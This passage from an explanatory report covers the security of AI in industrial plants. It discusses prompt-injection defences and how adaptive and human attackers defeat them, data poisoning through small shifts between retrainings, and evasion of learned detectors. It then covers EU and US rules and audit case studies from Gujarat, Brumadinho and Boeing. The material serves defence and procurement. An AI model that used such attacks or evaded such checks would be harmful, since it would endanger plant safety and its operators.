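These systems have drawbacks. CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 77% of test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected model. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower or more expensive to run. Like account permissions, the rules can't detect a false value inside a permitted action.

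Checking the model's output can work when the software has exact criteria to check against. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets to a persistent attacker. A program that checked the answers before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A plant could use this method to keep passwords out of answers, but to check a pressure limit, the program would need a trusted record to compare with the answer.

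A low attack success rate from a supplier therefore means little without details of the test. For example, in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the markers around a user's text and reported attack success rates of 1.83% to 8.17%, but they used 1,200 prepared attacks on models that are now old. A buyer should ask how many attempts the attackers had, whether they knew about the defence and whether they included humans. On a selected set of cases studied by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

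### Logs, drift and attack

Logs can help staff recognise an attack and find its source. Each entry should include the AI application's identity, the model version, the time, the inputs and the output. For an assistant, it should also include the documents the assistant read. The application's account shouldn't be able to alter the logs, or an intruder who takes over the account could erase the evidence.

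Logging the inputs of most sensor models takes little storage. A detector that reads 51 values a second receives about 4.4 million a day, which take up roughly 35 megabytes at eight bytes each. Reviewing the logs takes more effort than storing them, and an assistant's logs may contain confidential documents that also need protection.

Monitoring has to distinguish an attack from drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) separates two kinds of drift. In data drift, familiar conditions become more or less common, as when a waterworks receives muddy water more often. In concept drift, the relationship the model learned changes, for example when a new coagulant requires a different dose for the same water. Concept drift is harder to detect because the inputs can look the same as before while the outputs become wrong.

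The size of a change in sensor readings doesn't show whether someone caused it. Chemical analysers at the SWaT water-treatment testbed drifted by as much as 18 times their normal spread between the attack-free recording and the later one, which included attacks, as probes became dirty and reagents ran out. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* attributes none of this drift to the attacks. An attacker who imitated the drift could change readings by much more than most detectors tolerate.

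Engineers can narrow down the cause with two comparisons. First, they can run logged inputs through a verified copy of the model. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the live model or its software has changed. This test works for a predictive model that always gives the same output for the same inputs, but not for a language model with built-in randomness. If the outputs match, engineers can compare the inputs with a laboratory sample or a separate instrument. If these agree, the process itself may have changed. If they differ, the sensor reading is wrong, and maintenance records and network logs may show whether the sensor failed or someone falsified the reading.

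These comparisons fail if the attacker also controls the second instrument or the logs. They are also less reliable against slow poisoning, such as the small shifts between retrainings that Kravchik and colleagues used, because each shift looks like the error of a sensor that needs calibration. Retraining automatically whenever accuracy falls is therefore risky, because it trains the model to accept whatever caused the change. It is safer to find the cause first, even if the plant has to use its fallback for a few days.

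### What to obtain from the supplier

A plant needs the supplier's help with most of these things, and it has the most influence over the supplier before it signs the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC list several terms to negotiate.

The supplier should state where the model runs and whether it needs a permanent internet connection. A model on the plant's own computers keeps process data on site and still works if the connection fails. But the three downloadable models that Kurakin and colleagues tested had almost no resistance to injection, so a plant that runs one of them locally should put tighter limits on the tools and documents the model can use.

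The contract should also specify what data the supplier keeps, where it keeps them, and whether it may train models on them. Deleting the original files may not remove all the data, because a model can retain traces of the readings it learned from. The agencies point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders regardless of the contract's terms.

The contract should give operators the right to switch off the AI features and list what else stops working when they do. The plant can test this before accepting the product by switching the features off and disconnecting the supplier's network link.

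Suppliers should notify customers of software vulnerabilities, and the agencies also want them to report any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should also ask for notice before the supplier replaces the model, so that they can repeat their tests. A small waterworks may be unable to get all these terms from a large supplier, but it can still choose a lower authority level for the application.

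## What laws and standards require before deployment

The law requires makers to provide some protections, so buyers don't have to negotiate for them. The European Union has the most detailed rules for industrial AI. The AI Act covers certain uses of AI, the Machinery Regulation covers machines and their safety components, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software or connect to a network. All three mainly bind makers, and none requires the company that runs a plant to have an outsider examine an AI application before switching it on.

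A maker uses a conformity assessment to show that a product meets the law. It can often do the assessment itself, by testing the product, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration. For some products it must use a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has approved for the task. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Either route is easier if the product follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, because authorities then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

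### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, largely because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, whose dates Digital Policy Alert tracks.

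| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in critical infrastructure (AI Act) |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in other regulated products (AI Act), and the latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

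Older guides give August 2026 as the date for critical infrastructure, but National Law Review confirms that this date has moved. The consolidated Machinery Regulation on the EU's official law website dates from May 2026, so it lacks the July changes. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks every change in the Act's full text.

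### AI in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries, chemical plants and factories are not on this list, although some of their equipment falls under other rules.

A safety component is a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that suggests cheaper pumping schedules would probably not be a safety component, but a learned chlorine controller probably would be, even if the supplier sells it as a way to save chemicals.

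If a PLC enforces hard bounds that keep the dose harmless whatever the model outputs, the supplier could argue that a model failure endangers nobody. The definition doesn't settle whether such safeguards count. For AI in regulated products, the law firm Paul Weiss advises makers to consider guardrails against realistic failure modes, since those failure modes can make a system high-risk whatever its stated purpose. A buyer who hears the supplier's argument should check that an attacker who controls the model can't also change the bounds.

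Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It is the clearest binding text on the attacks that researchers have tried on industrial AI. But it requires measures against them only "where appropriate" and sets no minimum level of protection, so a detector that still misses a third of attacks after robust training does not automatically break the law. Harmonised standards may add detail, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on them is continuing despite the postponement.

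Under European Union law, the maker of an AI system for critical infrastructure, such as one that sets the chlorine dose for a city's water, assesses its own system and does not need an outside assessor. The July amendments list the kinds of AI that notified bodies, the outside assessors, can apply to assess. The only stand-alone uses on the list are biometric, so a system that identifies people by their faces from a distance may need outside assessment.

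Operators of high-risk systems will also have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, but they won't have to test its security. All companies that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, though since July they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many energy, water and manufacturing companies to manage cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, and requires their management to approve the measures. The directive covers AI like any other software, but it doesn't require an independent review of each application.

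An operator can also legally count as the maker of an AI system. A utility that uses a general-purpose assistant as a safety component must carry out the conformity assessment. The original supplier must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the utility should check the terms for this before it starts.

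A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amendments don't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may help customers of a city-run waterworks but not those of a private one.

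### Learned safety components in machines

The July amendments took machinery out of most of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim was to spare manufacturers two separate assessments, one for the AI component and one for the complete machine. The Commission must now add requirements matching those in the AI Act, including Article 15, to the Machinery Regulation. The law requires them to apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should see the text earlier, although IBF Solutions describes that date as the deadline for publishing them.

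The matching requirements also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the AI Act's duties for operators. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay directly under the AI Act, so a factory that buys a boiler and a press, each with a safety device that uses machine learning, may have to deal with two sets of rules.

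The security requirements in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), apply from January 2027. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This wording seems broad enough to include poisoning and evasion, but it does not mention either, and an assessor could reasonably read it as covering only intruders who change the program.

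A notified body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A European Parliament summary lists them among six higher-risk categories, alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the maker sells it.

That describes most models in use, according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company. Intertek nevertheless argues that the regulation depends on what a system can do, not just on when it learns. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* concludes that pre-trained models may be covered if they behave adaptively in operation. Intertek has a commercial interest in this broad reading, which would bring certifiers more work.

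The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because a frozen model doesn't evolve. But the regulation allows the Commission to add a category if standards are lacking or if existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Both problems also affect frozen models, so the purpose of the list favours the broad reading. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that draft chapters of an official guide exist, and the finished guide may settle the question. Until then, a buyer should ask the maker which reading it used.

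### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act deals mainly with ordinary faults, such as the open database in Rockwell's LogixAI. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must supply security updates and draw up a software bill of materials.

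The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers assess most products themselves, but it puts intrusion detection systems in a stricter class that requires an outside assessment. An AI product that monitors a plant's network may therefore get an external check that one controlling its pumps does not. The Act's harmonised standards are also late. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, describes a proposed two-month delay.

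Under the amended rules, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The preamble to the European Union's amendments limits this to requirements that the declaration of conformity covers. If a supplier restricts access to its database, patches its code and signs a declaration, but never tests whether false readings can cause the model to make errors, the declaration would not, on a careful reading, cover this kind of attack, known as evasion. A buyer can check by asking the supplier which of the attacks named in Article 15 it tested.

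### One safety camera on a robot arm

Consider a robot arm in a factory, with a camera and a learned model that stops the arm when a person comes close. The maker sells it in the EU in spring 2027. The type of model and the way it reaches the market determine who must check it:

| How the camera system is sold | Model counts as self-evolving | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the robot by its maker | Notified body, for the camera system only | Maker may assess itself |
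| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Maker may assess itself if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |

The condition in the last cell is hard to meet because, EUROGIP reports, the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. A frozen model could therefore need an outside assessor if a specialist company sells it separately, but not if the robot's maker builds the same model into the robot. A factory that builds the robot for its own use counts as the maker and has to follow the same procedure.

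In the most common form of outside assessment, the notified body studies the technical file, examines a specimen and carries out tests. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the file to contain a risk assessment that covers foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour. For functions that depend on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's data, development, testing and limitations, but it doesn't have to include the training data. If the design passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years.

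People who did not build the product carry out the notified body's assessment, which could find serious faults, but several things could still go unreviewed. For example, until the new AI requirements apply, no rule specifically requires the notified body to test whether a pattern on someone's jacket can hide that person from the camera, though a good assessor might do so anyway.

The assessor also examines a representative specimen, not the robot as installed at the factory. Someone else has to check whether the factory sends the video through a network that an intruder can reach, and whether the supplier has a permanent remote connection.

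Other AI on the same robot may get no outside check. Suppose a second model sets the arm's speed to increase production, and the notified body examines only the camera system. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres if the arm takes half a second to stop, but about 1.3 metres if the second model raises the speed so that stopping takes 0.8 seconds. A camera that reacts at a distance of one metre would be adequate in the first case but dangerous in the second, even if it worked correctly. The robot's maker has to consider such interactions in its risk assessment, but may be the only one to check that assessment.

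Retraining is the largest gap. After certification, the maker must tell the notified body about changes to the approved design that could affect compliance. But an integrator or the factory may retrain the model on local images. The law requires a new assessment only if the change is a "substantial modification", which means that the original maker did not plan it and that it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Retraining that makes the camera easier to deceive may not qualify, because a new guard is not the obvious remedy.

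The buyer also has no automatic right to the evidence. The notified body may release its report only with the maker's agreement. The machine must keep data on its safety decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. A factory that wants the report, or wants to use the data to investigate a suspected attack, should write those rights into the contract.

### Voluntary standards and American rules

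A company can use voluntary standards to fill some of these gaps. The United States relies more on such standards and on sector-specific rules than on a general AI law.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Attacks on the model | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | No specific requirements | The company itself or a certifier |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Covered directly | Developer and operator, preferably with independent testers |
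| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Covered in general terms | The company itself |
| NERC reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main North American power grid | No specific requirements | The company, with audits by the regulator |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Those who use AI to control critical infrastructure in the state | Only through the framework they choose | The company itself |

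IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones and gives each a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against attackers with sophisticated methods and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 against attackers who also have extensive resources.

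Certifiers assess companies and products against the series under schemes such as ISASecure and the international IECEE scheme. Buyers need to check which part a certificate covers, because part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops products and part 4-2 covers a component's technical features. Neither part measures how easily someone can deceive a learned model, so a certified controller could still run a detector that is easy to fool. Private certificates also don't earn the legal presumption in the Machinery Regulation, which applies only to certificates from official EU cybersecurity schemes.

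ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote EN 304 223 specifically for the security of AI. Its 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers should test a system before they release it, and operators should test it before they deploy it. The standard also recommends, but does not require, independent security testers with relevant skills, which brings it closer to independent review than any of the EU laws. It sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. A company that wants a firm requirement has to write the independent test and the pass mark into its own contract.

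NIST's framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage AI risks. It is voluntary, as is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC. NIST is developing a version of the framework for critical infrastructure and has published a draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. A reviewer can use these documents to choose questions, but none of them leads to certification.

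The closest American equivalent to a compulsory check before deployment is in the electricity sector. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires companies to assess new equipment for vulnerabilities before adding it to the control systems with the greatest potential impact. This would cover a server running an AI application if the server belongs to such a system. The company may do the assessment itself. The usual methods would find an open port or a missing patch, but not whether false readings could mislead the application.

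Water utilities have a looser duty. Federal law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. A utility could install a machine-learning controller for chemical dosing just after one assessment and not have to assess it formally until the next.

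Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires anyone who deploys AI to control infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Act requires this policy only after deployment, and it doesn't require an outside review.

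## Whether independent review finds faults

The law mostly lets companies decide whether to have outsiders examine an industrial AI application, so the case for independent review depends on whether it works. No published trial appears to have compared plants whose AI had an independent security review with similar plants whose AI had none. If attackers tampered with the AI at one plant in 100 each year and review halved that rate (both figures are guesses), a trial that counted incidents would need about 4,700 plants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

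A study that counted faults would require far fewer plants, but it would also require a second, trustworthy measurement to show what the reviewers missed or hid. The closest experiment with such a measurement was about pollution rather than software.

### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

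Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, and the other 233 got a new one with four changes:

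- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

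A one-in-five chance of a recheck may sound small, but it adds up. If an auditor falsified the readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but rechecks found that only 56% were. So auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The gap was widest for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and rechecks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

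The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm and found that those written under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The firms therefore knew how to measure pollution correctly and did so when it was in their financial interest.

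The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone, because an auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the extra money without auditing more accurately.

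### What the plants did about it

Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of this estimate comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

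The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while those slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, the share was under 10%.

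Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with this reform. The adoption shows that an ordinary public authority was willing to use the system, but not that the reports stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warn that recheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

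### How far the result carries over to AI

Much the same conflict of interest arises when a supplier chooses and pays its own security assessor, because the supplier, like a textile plant in Gujarat, has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The conflict can also arise inside the company that buys the application. The board may want an honest report while the project manager wants permission to start, and a reviewer hired by the project manager has a reason to please that manager.

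Rechecking works less well for the security of an anomaly detector than for dust emissions from a chimney. A second engineer can measure the dust concentration with the same instrument, but security has no single correct value, and two competent testers may try different attacks and find different faults. If one tester finds faults and the other reports none, the difference doesn't prove dishonesty.

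Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for the report secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A company could do this on a test copy of the application, for example by giving a forecasting tool permission to write to a set point it should only read. A reviewer who missed the extra permission probably didn't log in as the application and try to change the set point. But planted faults only test whether the reviewer can find weaknesses that the company knows how to create, and a good result wouldn't show that the reviewer could find a subtle backdoor.

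The experiment also provides little evidence about skill, because Gujarat's auditors already had it and better incentives were enough to make them use it. Few people know both prompt injection and chemical dosing, and an honest reviewer who knows only one will still miss faults in the other.

### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale, and its collapse killed 270 people according to the SEC (2022), the US financial markets regulator, or 272 according to most Brazilian and German accounts. About four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026).

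Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor:

$$F = \frac{\text{strength available to resist sliding}}{\text{strength needed to prevent sliding}}$$

A dam is about to fail when its factor of safety, $F$, is 1. The Brumadinho dam had a factor of 1.09, a margin of 9%, for the case in which trapped water can't drain away. Brazil's comptroller general, the CGU, had accused Vale of sending the mining authority false information. CGU's *Parecer Conjur 404 2022* (2022) summarises Vale's defence that no rule required a factor of 1.3, or any other minimum, when trapped water can't drain. Vale added that members of an expert panel had known about the 1.09 and had not been alarmed.

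Even by Vale's account, someone had calculated the worrying number. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* gives a harsher account, in which TÜV SÜD employees saw that the dam fell short and adopted a faulty new calculation method instead of refusing to certify it.

The SEC's complaint, quoted by NYU Law, alleges that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, hid important information from its dam auditors, and removed auditors and firms that threatened its chances of getting a declaration. Vale told the CGU that one such firm, Tractebel, was replaced by mutual consent. Vale settled the SEC's case without a full trial, so these points remain allegations (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

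Brazilian authorities have made firmer findings. SteelOrbis' *Vale pays fine for misinformation about safety of collapsed waste dam* reports that the CGU concluded Vale's stability declaration was positive when it should have been negative. The CGU fined Vale 86.3 million reais, about $17.6 million, and Brasil de Fato reports that the Superior Court of Justice unanimously upheld the fine. The CGU also decided to fine TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit for giving the mining authority documents with fraudulent information. According to the CGU's *Nota Tecnica 2449 2024* (2024), on the unit's request for reconsideration, that fine was 18,210.51 reais, less than $4,000. A fine that small is unlikely to persuade an inspection company to turn down a large client.

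Other cases are still open almost eight years after the collapse. Criminal hearings in Brazil began in February 2026 with 17 defendants and should continue into 2027. In April, Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the Superior Court of Justice had reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed in 2024.

In Munich, about 1,500 people are claiming €600 million in damages from TÜV SÜD over the Brumadinho dam collapse in Brazil. KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that the case was due to resume on 2 December after a six-month break, without the commissioned technical opinions. One issue is whether the German parent company is responsible for the collapse. *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims, adds that Munich prosecutors have investigated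 a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 without bringing charges, and that the time limit for charges expires in January 2029. A company that relies on an inspector's name should check which legal entity signs the report and what that entity would be liable for.

### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A report by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

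"Conflicted representation" refers to how the United States certifies aircraft. Congress requires the FAA to have a programme that delegates some of the work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The representative didn't pass the concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design. The committee called the failure to deal with these concerns a core contributing factor in the crash.

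The certification's scope was also too narrow. The aircraft met the legal requirements, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said "it was compliant and not safe". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond to the problem within four seconds, and Boeing made faulty assumptions about how pilots who didn't know about MCAS would react. An AI application could pass a review in the same way if the reviewers assumed, without testing it, that an operator would notice a bad chlorine dose in time.

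Boeing's representatives were not independent reviewers, since they worked for the company that built the aircraft. A regulator's approval does not make a supplier's internal assessors independent.

### Payment, access, scope and authority

The table compares the reformed audits in Gujarat with the two failures. The entries on payment and access at Brumadinho are the SEC's allegations.

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Brumadinho | Boeing 737 MAX |
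|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Central fund, with a fee that didn't depend on a favourable result | Vale removed firms that threatened its declaration | Boeing employed the representatives |
| Access | Auditors and recheckers took their own measurements | Vale hid information from its auditors | The FAA did not hear about concerns raised inside Boeing |
| Scope | Fixed list of pollutants with legal limits | Vale disputed that any minimum safety factor applied | Rules relied on assumptions about pilots |
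| Authority | The regulator could close a plant, but mostly acted on extreme readings | A positive declaration followed despite the factor of 1.09 | Internal concerns did not lead to adequate changes |

The two disasters can't show how often outside or delegated review fails, because investigators study dams that collapse and aircraft that crash, not inspections that lead to a weak dam being repaired. The evidence from Gujarat gives a much better idea of how often reports are false, but it covers only one kind of audit in one state.

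### Certificates, penetration tests and outside AI testing

Evidence from computer security is closer to industrial AI in subject but weaker in method, because none of the security tests below had a randomised comparison group.

A certifier checks a product against a written list of requirements. This works for requirements that any competent person can verify, such as whether a controller rejects unsigned software. It doesn't reveal weaknesses that the list omits, and IEC 62443 doesn't cover how easily someone can deceive a learned model. There seem to be no studies comparing the later security records of certified and uncertified industrial AI products, so a certificate is evidence only for the properties that the certifier examined.

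In a penetration test, specialists try to break in as an attacker would. If they succeed, they have proved that a fault exists. The attacks in Booz Allen's laboratory, for instance, are strong evidence that the defences there were inadequate. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, because the testers may have given up too early.

Judging by the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, a reviewer who stopped after ten attempts would have found only about half of the weaknesses that 100 attempts exposed.

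The faults a review finds also depend on which model it tests. In the simulated nuclear control room, 50 attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but testing any single model would have revealed only 13 to 18 of them. Changing the model after the review therefore calls for a new test.

The best evidence that outsiders find faults the developers missed comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Their adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences that had looked almost perfect in the original tests. But these researchers were more persistent as well as independent, and the developers might have found the same faults with the same methods. Suppliers sometimes find serious faults themselves, as Rockwell did with its open database.

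Some outside evaluators see only documents. The researchers who criticised Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 could spot the model's weaker resistance to prompt injection because Anthropic had published the figures. Without them, only people who could test the model would have found the decline. Anthropic then reported better resistance in the next version, but this doesn't show that the criticism caused the improvement.

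### From finding a fault to preventing an incident

A review reduces risk only if someone repairs the faults that reviewers find. If reviewers find a share $f$ of the serious faults, and the company or supplier repairs a share $r$ of those before the application starts, the review removes a share $f \times r$ of the serious faults. With invented figures of 70% found and 60% repaired, it removes 42%. Raising the share found to 90% would increase this to 54%, while raising the share repaired to 90% instead would increase it to 63%.

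At both Brumadinho and Boeing, someone noticed a warning sign, but the organisation didn't act on it adequately. More skilled inspectors might have made little difference. In Gujarat, the new system made reports far more truthful, but most plants slightly above the limit didn't clean up.

A repair can also make something else worse, as with the network detectors that missed more attacks after retraining. A reviewer therefore needs to retest more than the original fault.

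Showing that a review prevented an incident is even harder. Repairing a fault prevents an attack only if an intruder would have used that fault and had no equally good alternative. For example, nobody can tell whether Rockwell prevented an attack by closing its open database. A reviewer who advertises a number of "prevented attacks" is probably counting faults.

The evidence on what makes a review useful is strongest for paying reviewers in a way that doesn't reward a favourable verdict and having someone recheck their work, though the Gujarat experiment tested these only together. The fee also has to cover the time that proper testing takes. If testing an application properly takes 20 days and a firm offers a full review for the price of five days' work, the company should ask which tests the firm will leave out.

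The case for full access and for authority to stop a deployment is persuasive, though it rests on the two disasters and common sense rather than on controlled comparisons. Reviewers can't assess the installed application from the supplier's demonstration copy, and they can't rely on an operator's response that nobody has tested. They also need to report to someone who can delay the start and doesn't depend on the project's success. The Boeing representative raised concerns inside the company but not with the FAA, which could have refused to certify the aircraft.

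## How a board could require independent review before deployment

A project manager at a waterworks who commissions a security review of a new chlorine controller can also pick a lenient reviewer, cut the review short, or start the controller before anyone has repaired the faults. A company's board of directors can prevent this because it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and can decide what management needs its consent to do. Only the board can waive a review rule it has made, whereas the chief executive can waive one made by the head of engineering.

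A recent court case shows how far this authority goes. The board of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, suspended and then dismissed its long-serving chief executive. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company disputes, ruled that the directors had acted within their authority and in good faith. In its opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, the court accepted that the chief executive was a good operator but found that the directors could rationally see his resistance to their oversight as a threat to the company. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that strong financial results don't shield an executive from removal. So a chief executive who skipped a compulsory AI review could not count on months of savings as a defence.

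### What the law expects of directors

Delaware's rules matter because about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated there. Its courts require directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's main risks to the board, and not to knowingly ignore what they learn from it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching it, but they have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

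The leading case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, to go ahead. In 2015, listeria in the company's products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold. According to the complaint, the company received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular food safety reports and no scheduled time to discuss food safety. The only mention of the subject in that year's board minutes was a remark that a recent outside audit had gone well.

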